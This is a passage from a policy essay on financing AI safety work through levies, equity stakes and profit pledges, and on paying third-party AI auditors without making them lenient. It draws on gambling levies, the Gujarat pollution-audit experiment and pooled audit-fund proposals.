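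Agricultural research levies suit cases where the payers get most of the benefit. Australian grain growers pay about 1 per cent of the sale value of their crops, mostly for research. The government matches the industry's research spending up to 0.5 per cent of the value of its output. In 2011 an official inquiry recommended halving that limit, partly because farmers had good reason to pay for much of the research themselves, but the government kept it. A similar levy on AI developers would suit work on reliability better than work that protects outsiders, a limit it shares with Romer's industry vote.

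Britain's gambling levy is a closer precedent, because the companies that pay it are not the people at risk. Until 2025, gambling companies chose how much to give to research, prevention and treatment. An opinion piece, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), puts these contributions at about £6 million a year around 2013 and accuses the industry of favouring organisations that blamed individual gamblers rather than addictive products.

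The compulsory levy began in April 2025. GamCare's *The Statutory Levy* gave the planned rates as 1 per cent of gross gambling yield (roughly, stakes minus winnings paid out) for online operators, 0.4 per cent for land-based casinos and betting shops, and 0.1 per cent for arcades, bingo halls and society lotteries. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, invoices operators each September based on the previous financial year. It calculates most invoices from returns that operators already file, so it doesn't need a new system for measuring the levy's base.

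The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, compared with an original aim of £90 million to £100 million a year by 2027. Online and other remote operators paid about 83 per cent of it. The first-year total was about 20 times the voluntary total of 2013, but the increase over the last voluntary years was smaller. LabourList reports that industry-approved funding for GamCare alone had grown to tens of millions by 2025.

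Half of the money from the gambling levy goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research, and gambling companies have no say in how the government spends it, according to Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*. The research share for 2025–26 was £22.1 million. Innovate UK's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* lists a new research centre, 32 rapid evidence reviews and 19 research partnerships among the early results. It is too soon to know whether any of this has reduced gambling harm.

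The change was hard on some existing charities. GambleAware, which had distributed much of the voluntary money, closed, and SBC News (2026) reports that several charities worried about future funding. In March 2026 the government invited charities to apply to a "rapidly established" short-term fund while it prepared permanent arrangements, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). According to LabourList, officials rejected some independent charities for unspecified reasons while approving older ones with reserves built up from industry money. If so, the old donors' choices still affect who gets funded, even though they no longer control the money. An AI levy could have the same problem if it favoured organisations with long track records, because developers and a few large donors have funded many of them.

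North Carolina reserves a fixed sum instead of a percentage. Its law sends $2 million a year to gambling treatment and education from a sports betting tax that raised about $143 million in the last fiscal year, according to Triad City Beat's *North Carolina's Sports Betting Boom Raises a New Question* (2026). Reserving 1 per cent of the operators' $795 million in gross wagering revenue would have provided about $8 million.

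For AI safety, a levy set as a percentage of revenue seems better than a fixed sum, because the industry is growing quickly and the risk probably is too. A small levy on AI revenue above an exempt amount would be fairly easy to audit, and a public research council could choose which projects to fund. The legislature should still review the rate every few years and let the fund save money it cannot yet spend well. Fees reserved for audits need separate rules, because the developers paying them have a direct interest in the findings.

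## Equity stakes and profit-sharing pledges

An AI developer can hand over shares instead of paying a levy in cash. The shares entitle their owner to part of the company's future profits. Because this requires no cash, it suits companies that have a high market value but little profit to tax.

Suppose a company with 95 shares issues another 5 to a public fund. The fund then owns 5 per cent of the company, and the existing shareholders' stake falls from 100 to 95 per cent. They bear the cost, because the transfer doesn't make it more expensive to serve customers. The fund can't pay researchers in shares, so it has to collect dividends, sell part of its stake or borrow against it.

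In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic announced a fund that would hold some of the company's shares and belong to the company itself. OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns part of the business. US Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the federal government half of every large AI company. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Companies that signed it would promise to donate part of their profits, rather than shares, if those profits ever became enormous.

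| | Anthropic's fund | OpenAI Foundation | Sanders bill | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Anthropic's shares | OpenAI's shares | New shares that companies must issue | Profits of companies that sign |
| Size | 5%, possibly rising | About 26% in October 2025 | 50% | A rising share of very large profits |
| Who votes the shares | Nobody | The foundation | A federal commission | No shares |
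| When the money arrives | Undisclosed at announcement | No fixed timetable | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year | After profits pass a threshold |
| Who decides the spending | Undisclosed at announcement | The foundation's board | Congress | Whoever the contract names |
| Money reserved for safety research | None | An unspecified part of $25 billion could qualify | None | None |
| Money reserved for audits | None | None | None | None |

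### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic plans to commit 5 per cent of its shares at the outset, and its board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the listing value of $1.5 trillion, 5 per cent is $75 billion on paper. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) puts the stake at about 847 million shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price of $83. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) describes the $1.5 trillion as a "fully diluted" value, which also counts shares that a company has promised but not yet issued. This probably explains the difference.

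The planned stake's paper value changes quickly. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $88.91 on their second, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Faisal and Zinner, 2026). That fall cut its value by about $7 billion, some 20 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

Anthropic did not disclose the baseline when it announced the fund. According to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing a TechCrunch report, the baseline is the offer price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. The fund would then own 7 per cent of a company worth $2.25 trillion. A 50 per cent rise in the share price would therefore more than double the value of the fund's stake, from $75 billion to about $158 billion.

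The terms for later additions are less clear. If each addition requires the share price to rise by half its original value, a tripling of the price would allow four additions and a 13 per cent stake. If each requires a 50 per cent rise from the previous step, a tripling would allow only two additions and a 9 per cent stake. At a company value of $4.5 trillion, the difference is worth $180 billion. Business Today notes that the additions are discretionary and that Anthropic had not said whether the stake is capped.

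Stockholders must approve the initial commitment, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* predicted they would do so only after the listing. In November, after the listing, the Associated Press still described the fund as planned. UA.News reports that the fund has received its shares, but Faisal, drawing on the same TechCrunch estimate, says only that Anthropic has committed them. It is therefore unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, so they can approve it by themselves if that vote decides the matter.

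The fund itself will have no vote because it will hold Class N shares, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares and generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company (LLC) so that it could switch between different types of giving. A registered charity has to serve charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can take it to court if it doesn't. The LLC answers to Anthropic, unless the company binds itself otherwise. Sultan and Shah report that the company promised to release details of the fund's governance in the following months. Until then, Anthropic's board is the most likely final authority. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial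 interest in the company elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Anthropic's examples are large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI. The company has reserved nothing for safety research or audits.

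Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. By the same reasoning, safety work with little commercial value, including much exploratory research, would belong in the fund. Anthropic could add it without changing the fund's purpose. Audits of Anthropic would be more awkward, since the company would own the fund that paid its auditors.

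### The OpenAI Foundation

According to Faisal, Anthropic describes its fund as roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. But Anthropic would own its fund, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI and appoints the company's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

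The foundation announced an initial $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", meaning technical ways of limiting the harm AI might do. It didn't say how much each would receive or by when. Some safety research would presumably count as resilience work, but the foundation set no minimum for it and reserved nothing for independent audits.

The OpenAI foundation's control of the company may matter more for safety than its grants. A foundation committee oversees safety at OpenAI and can stop the company from releasing a model, a power Anthropic's fund would not have. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so largely the same people supervised the business and ran it.

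### Government ownership

The Sanders bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue 100 more. The government would receive half of every class of share, so a company could not meet its obligation with non-voting stock alone.

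A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose representatives for the companies' boards. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. Commissioners could not own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and they could not join one for five years after leaving the commission. They would have to promote public safety alongside worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect their board representatives from lawsuits for putting these goals ahead of profit.

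The commission could therefore press a developer to pay for audits or delay a dangerous release. However, it could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies, which seems to rule out slowing several of them down at once. A developer that slowed down alone might lose customers to a less careful rival.

Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans, health care, education, housing and the environment. A half stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion would support a payout of $37.5 billion, slightly more than the $34 billion safety budget implied by Jones's method at an elasticity of 0.01. But the bill reserves none of the payout for safety research or audits.

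The shares would also be hard to turn into cash. Under the bill, payouts must not require selling shares, but Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future. The commission would have to either sell shares anyway or use its influence on the board to obtain a dividend.

The rule for later share issues may do more economic damage than the initial transfer. Whenever a company issued shares to raise money, it would have to give the government an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it in private hands, and raises $10 billion to buy computers. If the computers are worth what they cost, the existing private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion and the government's rises to $55 billion. Those owners break even only if the computers add $20 billion to the company's value. They would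 have a strong reason to want the company to borrow the money instead, or to invest less.

Elon Musk has promised to give one SpaceX share to every American child, worth about $11 billion in total, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*. That is about $150 each for 72 million children. The gift would spread the gains from AI widely, but it would not solve the free-rider problem, because each family would still decide for itself whether to donate its $150 to safety research.

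### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a company's windfall as a share of world economic output. In a schedule roughly like their illustration, a company owes 1 per cent of the part of its yearly profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of any profits above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with profits of $200 billion owes $0.8 billion, and one with profits of $2 trillion owes about $171 billion.

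"The Windfall Clause" (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies pledge to donate part of any extremely large future profits. Signing costs a company very little while such profits remain unlikely, and it may win some goodwill. A company already close to a windfall has much more to lose, so it is best to collect signatures before anyone knows which company will succeed. The contract would need to define profit carefully, since a signatory might otherwise move its earnings to an affiliate that had not signed. The donations are meant to benefit humanity broadly, and the proposal does not reserve any for safety research or audits.

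### Gaining from AI's growth

A fund that holds AI shares has the same conflict of interest as a donor who holds them. Suppose a government proposes to delay releases until developers pass certain tests, and the delay would cut Anthropic's value by 10 per cent. The fund would lose $7.5 billion, and all shareholders together would lose $150 billion. If the rule lowered the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, that reduction would be worth $340 billion to Americans alone by Jones's method.

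A fund that cared only about the public would support the rule in this example. But its managers, and the charities that depend on them, might care more about how much it can give away. The possible extra shares sharpen this conflict, because reaching $124.50 a share could raise the fund's stake from 5 to 7 per cent of a $2.25 trillion company, a gain of $45 billion. A delay that kept the price just below that level could cost the fund that gain.

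Anthropic's fund could not vote against restraint, and the company has promised not to use the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving. That promise would also prevent the fund from using the money to campaign for stricter rules. Any bias would more likely affect which researchers and critics the fund paid.

The Sanders bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a precedent. That fund paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Voters who relied on similar cheques from AI companies might oppose rules that made the cheques smaller.

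A fund can reduce the conflict by selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of other assets. It would have to sell gradually, because Anthropic's planned stake of 847 million shares is nearly as large as the 980 million that the company and its founders sold in the public offering, and a quick sale would probably push down the price. Some of the conflict would remain after diversifying, because Anthropic is among the 15 largest listed companies and a fund that tracked the whole stock market would still own a lot of AI stock.

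### Money that arrives too late

Profits usually come after a company has built and sold its product, so if the worst danger arises while developers are training and testing systems, profits can compensate victims but cannot prevent the harm. This objection is strongest against the Windfall Clause, because a company that earns more than 1 per cent of world output will already have changed the economy.

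Shares largely avoid this delay, since investors pay today for profits they expect in the future. Selling 2 per cent of Anthropic's planned stake each year would raise about $1.5 billion at the listing value. That is more than the $0.92 billion the field could use responsibly in 2028, according to the forum model of AI safety donations. The OpenAI Foundation would find such sales harder to arrange because, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027. The foundation could still look for private buyers.

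A fund that sells shares early gives up any later gains. If the share price tripled, $1 billion of shares sold today would have been worth $3 billion. A fund that expects the danger from AI to grow along with the share price might reasonably keep most of its stake, as long as it sells enough to pay for urgent work.

Borrowing would let the fund spend now and keep all its shares, but it would worsen the conflict of interest. If the fund borrowed and spent $25 billion against shares worth $75 billion, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cut its net worth by 15 per cent. thezvi reports that Anthropic's junior debt yields around 8.5 per cent. At that rate, the fund would owe more than $2 billion a year in interest, and without dividends it would have to sell shares to pay it. Lenders might also force a sale after a crash, perhaps one caused by the kind of accident that safety research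 is meant to prevent. Selling a small part of the stake each year, on a schedule fixed in advance, would raise the money without debt and stop managers from waiting for a higher price.

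## Paying auditors without compromising them

Levies, donations and share sales could pay for audits as well as research. But a developer cares much more about what an audit of its own systems finds than about most grant-funded research. If it also pays for the audit, it can pressure the auditor over the findings without asking for anything improper.

### Why client-paid auditors are lenient

Most industries use the auditee-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Suppose an AI auditor charges $2 million a year for work that costs it $1.5 million, and expects to keep the client for another five years, for a total future profit of $2.5 million. If reporting a serious flaw creates a 40 per cent chance that the client will leave, reporting it costs the auditor $1 million on average. Hiding the flaw might carry a 5 per cent chance of exposure and a $5 million loss, or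 $250,000 on average. Even without a bribe, the auditor is then $750,000 better off on average if it hides the flaw.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for clients can favour them, consciously or unconsciously, until auditing becomes "rubber stamping".

Credit ratings are a well-known example. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating for its securities from one agency went to another. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

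Concern for their reputation should discourage auditors from being lenient, because customers have little use for a clean report from an auditor known to give one to everybody. This helps when a developer wants to convince sceptical customers, but a developer that only needs a certificate to satisfy a legal requirement may prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

Changing who pays would not remove every conflict of interest. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that some auditors will have worked for AI companies and may still own shares they cannot sell. Others may hope to work for the companies they assess. Addressing these conflicts would require rules on disclosure and waiting periods between jobs.

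### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from a study of factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

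Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
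4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of the two systems.

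Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particulates (fine airborne matter) exceeded the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would look legal without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

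The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, however. Under the new system, 39 per cent of particulate reports fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

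About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this reduction as 28 per cent. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reduction, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because it partly depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

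The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new system relative to the others. But it started at all of those plants at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

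The parts probably depend on one another. In the AI example, if a fund assigned the auditor, honesty would no longer cost the auditor $1 million, but the auditor could still save $300,000 by skipping tests. A one-in-five chance of a re-check would deter this if failing it meant losing $2.5 million of future profit, because the expected loss of $500,000 would exceed the savings. Re-checks without independent assignment would be less effective, because clients would still prefer lenient auditors.

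The central pool contained money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies would resist or evade a compulsory fee. According to J-PAL, Gujarat introduced such a fee in 2015, when it changed its rules so that software assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed amount.

### What may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can usually check it with the same equipment. AI auditors have no comparable instrument for deciding whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Two honest teams could disagree because they used different tests or because the developer updated the model between their visits. If a fund paid auditors for accuracy, it might be paying them to agree with whoever did the re-check.

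Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations employ only a few hundred people worldwide to assess the safety of frontier AI. They estimate that METR, a leading non-profit evaluator, has 21 to 50 staff, and that Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, has 15 to 20. A lottery might send deception specialists to assess biological risks. If only two organisations were qualified for a job, the developer could easily guess which one it would get.

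Gujarat's regulator could also act on what auditors found. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. 3ie, which helped fund the study, also credits court supervision of pollution rules, citizen activism and broad agreement that the old audits were failing. More accurate AI audits might change little without a regulator able to impose serious penalties.

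AI auditors also need continuing access to confidential information. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings to keep access to a developer's future models. Paying auditors centrally would not remove this pressure unless they also had a legal right of access.

Still, the same firms behaved differently under two payment systems, which suggests that selecting auditors for their skill and good character will not be enough if their income depends on the client.

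### Why bounties can fail

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) shows how paying AI auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch can leave the market with only weak auditors, even when the government's aim is to attract good ones. The study uses evolutionary game theory, in which participants gradually copy whatever earns others more. In its main version, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies interact repeatedly.

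In the model, a good auditor has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, and a weak one has no chance. Good auditing costs one unit of money more than clients will pay for it. Companies can see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to take precautions, but the government cannot see the auditor's quality.

Bova compares a bounty with steady pay that the government takes back if it finds the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's profit when either payment is worth 1.2 units.

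| How the companies behave | Good auditor, bounty | Weak auditor, bounty | Good auditor, steady pay | Weak auditor, steady pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If auditors earn only a bounty for each violation they catch, good auditors lose money, because companies behave safely when they face one and there is nothing to catch. Weak auditors then replace them, and the companies go back to being unsafe. Steady pay avoids this by rewarding good auditors for deterring unsafe behavior.

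Steady pay has limits too. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, a good auditor often misses an unsafe one and loses the payment. The payment would then have to be about 2.8 units for good auditing to be profitable. If companies are always safe, weak auditors earn more than good ones because they avoid the cost of good work, so audit quality can fall. Bova also finds that auditing can slow useful AI development when risks are low.

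The result depends on the government eventually learning which auditors missed something. It could learn of everyday failures by monitoring incident reports, but the first proof that an auditor missed the risk of a rare catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. Repeat tests could reveal some mistakes earlier, as they did in Gujarat. Auditors there were paid for accuracy and earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as a dirty one, so the pay was not a bounty for finding pollution.

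### Who else could pay

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for external audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In a paper, Brundage, AVERI colleagues and others consider several alternatives to auditees paying their own auditors. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but do not yet recommend any one arrangement because there is so little evidence.

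| Who pays | Who would normally choose the auditor | Main pressure on the findings | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Towards leniency | Buys only as much scrutiny as it needs |
| Government | A public agency | From politicians | Budgets and salaries may be too low |
| Insurer | The insurer | Towards accuracy about losses it covers | Little interest in losses it does not cover |
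| Donors | The donors or the auditor | From donors' own interests | Unpredictable, with no power to require access |
| Pooled audit fund | The fund | From whoever controls the fund | Needs a law, or companies willing to pay |

Public money makes auditors independent of developers but not of politicians. An administration that can stop CAISI from publishing its assessments could put similar pressure on auditors it pays. Funding also varies widely. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year (about $88 million), well above the rough figure implied by Transformer's comparison of the institute with CAISI.

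Insurers lose their own money if they underestimate a risk they cover, so they have good reason to want accurate audits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* therefore proposes compulsory liability insurance. In a separate post, the institute explains that insurers also gain from making their customers safer, because lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract more business. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive.

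Insurers have not yet shown that they can do this for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers also have no financial stake in losses above the policy limit, so they seem better suited to paying for audits of ordinary business failures than audits of catastrophic risks.

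Donors could pay for audits of dangers that insurers exclude. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, including money from AI company employees who, according to Brundage, want more accountability. Like other donors from the industry, they may own shares in the companies under review. The form of a donation also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider may be able to withdraw them.

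Industry money can come with some protection against industry control. British financial regulators can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. Meta initially put $130 million over six years into an irrevocable trust for the board that hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must approve ending any of them early. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. An auditor funded this way might be protected from dismissal but still worry about its future budget.

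### Fees for audit oversight and drug reviews

American law already makes companies pay for some independent oversight. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies, charges those companies and broker-dealers an "accounting support fee" and can take legal action against companies that do not pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, oversees the board.

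The PCAOB's compulsory fee pays for checking auditors' work, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues report that three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the reforms that created the PCAOB in 2002 did not include this rule. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting compulsory fees and reviewing audits, but not for a fund that chooses auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

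Drug reviews come closer to a pooled audit fund. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review their clinical trial results. The FDA decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, and a company cannot take its application to a more lenient reviewer.

The usual objection to industry fees is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Even if no reviewer's pay depends on a particular verdict, the agency may need the industry's money to keep its staff. If companies help negotiate the fees, they can ask for faster reviews in return, and hurried reviewers may miss dangers. Defenders of fees can reply that patients also suffer if an underfunded agency takes years to approve a useful drug. Both arguments have force, so the case for fees depends on who sets them and what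 companies can demand in exchange.

For AI, a fee on each model release would make the problem worse, because an audit that stopped a release could reduce the fund's income. An annual fee based on the developer's size would be safer. Legislators could fix the fee for several years, so that developers could not threaten the budget after an unwelcome report.

### Following the money through a pooled fund

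A pooled audit fund collects money from many companies, then selects and pays their auditors itself. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues published one of the more detailed proposals for such a fund. They would require AI developers to pay in advance, arguing that these companies profit from the systems and know the most about their risks. Companies that use AI products would contribute later.

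The fee would reflect the expected work, based on the number of model families, major changes to them, the access auditors need and the complexity of the tests. Smaller companies would pay less. Charging by workload is fair in one sense, but it gives developers a reason to describe major updates as minor. A levy on AI revenue would avoid that incentive.

An independently governed fund administrator would collect the money and choose the auditors. It would belong to the body that designates IVOs, but neither developers nor IVOs would help run it. A publicly accountable body would approve its fees and budget, and outside accountants would check its books every year. The fund would have five budget accounts. The amounts below illustrate how it might divide $100 million.

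| Account | What it would pay for | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned audits and monitoring | 60 |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incident investigations and retesting | 15 |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Open grants for reusable tests, training and better access | 12 |
| Public reporting | Compiling and publishing combined findings | 3 |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits and appeals | 10 |

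The third and fourth accounts would pay for public goods that a developer buying its own audit would have little reason to fund. The protected reserve would let the fund investigate an incident without asking the developer for more money. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original auditor could veto use of the reserve.

Suppose the fund wants an audit of one developer's defences against cyber misuse and expects it to cost about $4 million. IVOs would bid by submitting detailed plans. A committee would first reject bidders without the necessary expertise, staff or security, then compare the others' prices. If several qualified, it could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object to an auditor because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

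The fund would then pay in stages, perhaps $1 million after data collection, $1.5 million when the auditor delivered evidence that others could inspect, and $1.5 million for the final report. It would accept the work if certified evaluators had done it and had followed the approved plan or justified any changes. An auditor would earn nothing extra for a favourable result. Nor would it earn more for finding more failures, which avoids the bounty problem in Bova's model.

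The body that designates IVOs would later review a random sample of audits, along with the highest-stakes ones and any that attracted credible complaints. It could accept an audit, require corrections or find it seriously deficient. If the evidence did not support the conclusions, the auditor would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. An auditor that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its IVO status.

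These reviews are weaker than Gujarat's re-checks in one respect. Every auditor under the Gujarat system knew that someone else might repeat a reading at random, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would fund repeat tests only after documented risks or problems with the evidence. A few random repeats would make careless work riskier for auditors, and the $15 million reserve in the example could pay for several.

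An auditor paid for following its plan would still collect its $4 million even if the plan called for the wrong tests. Under Bova's steady pay, the government could take the money back after an auditor missed a danger, but that could lead honest auditors to exaggerate every doubt. Withholding future work after repeated mistakes seems a better compromise, because even a good auditor will sometimes miss something.

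A fund that paid for all audits would also have great power over the auditors. An IVO with no other customer might adopt the fund's preferred methods and avoid criticising them. Letting insurers, governments and donors commission some audits themselves would reduce this danger, although developers would have to answer some of the same questions twice.

### What 0.05 per cent would raise

Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a simpler, voluntary fund in July 2025. Leading AI companies would contribute an amount linked to their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent of it. Top companies were then spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie considered comparable to the average audit fee of a large American listed company.

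Spending has grown quickly since then. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. If all of that counted towards a 0.05 per cent contribution, the four companies would pay about $360 million, or roughly $90 million each on average. If only the share for general-purpose AI counted, and that share were a quarter, the contribution would raise about $90 million in total. The companies would therefore have good reason to argue that a data centre also served ordinary cloud customers.

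Capital spending is a rather poor guide to who needs an audit. A frontier developer that rents its computing power may own few data centres and so contribute little, while its cloud provider pays for the buildings. A legislature could base the charge on AI revenue instead, or charge both the developer and the owner of the computers.

Even $90 million might be more than auditors could use well at first. If a thorough audit cost $10 million a year, $90 million would pay for audits of nine developers. The full $360 million would pay for 36, far more than today's few hundred specialists could audit. A new fund could start with a lower rate and spend part of the money on training auditors and developing tests.

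Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund and an independent non-profit could run it. The fund would choose and pay assessors, move them between companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. A voluntary fund like this could begin sooner than a compulsory one. But a company that disliked its auditor could stop contributing, and its rivals would then have to pay more, accept fewer audits or stop contributing too.

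### What the 2026 rules settle about payment

New American laws address who may audit AI more than how to keep auditors financially independent. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits for catastrophic risk every year from 2028. This requirement creates demand for auditors but does not by itself stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that a poorly designed audit requirement can encourage auditors to produce large numbers of cheap, low-quality reports.

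California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system for designating IVOs by 2028. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use an IVO. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Such rules may keep out unqualified firms, but Gujarat also certified its auditors, and they still filed false reports when the plants they audited paid them.

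Connecticut will select up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a pilot. According to the Institute for Law & AI, their certification would help companies defend themselves in court. That would make certificates more valuable to developers, and so make lenient certifiers more attractive. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months, but the institute expects developers to choose and pay the verifiers under both schemes.

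In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also voluntarily promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, and that disputes over publishing findings had already begun. Working inside a company may help evaluators see problems that an outsider would miss, but the company controls the terms unless a contract or law protects the evaluators' pay, access and right to publish.

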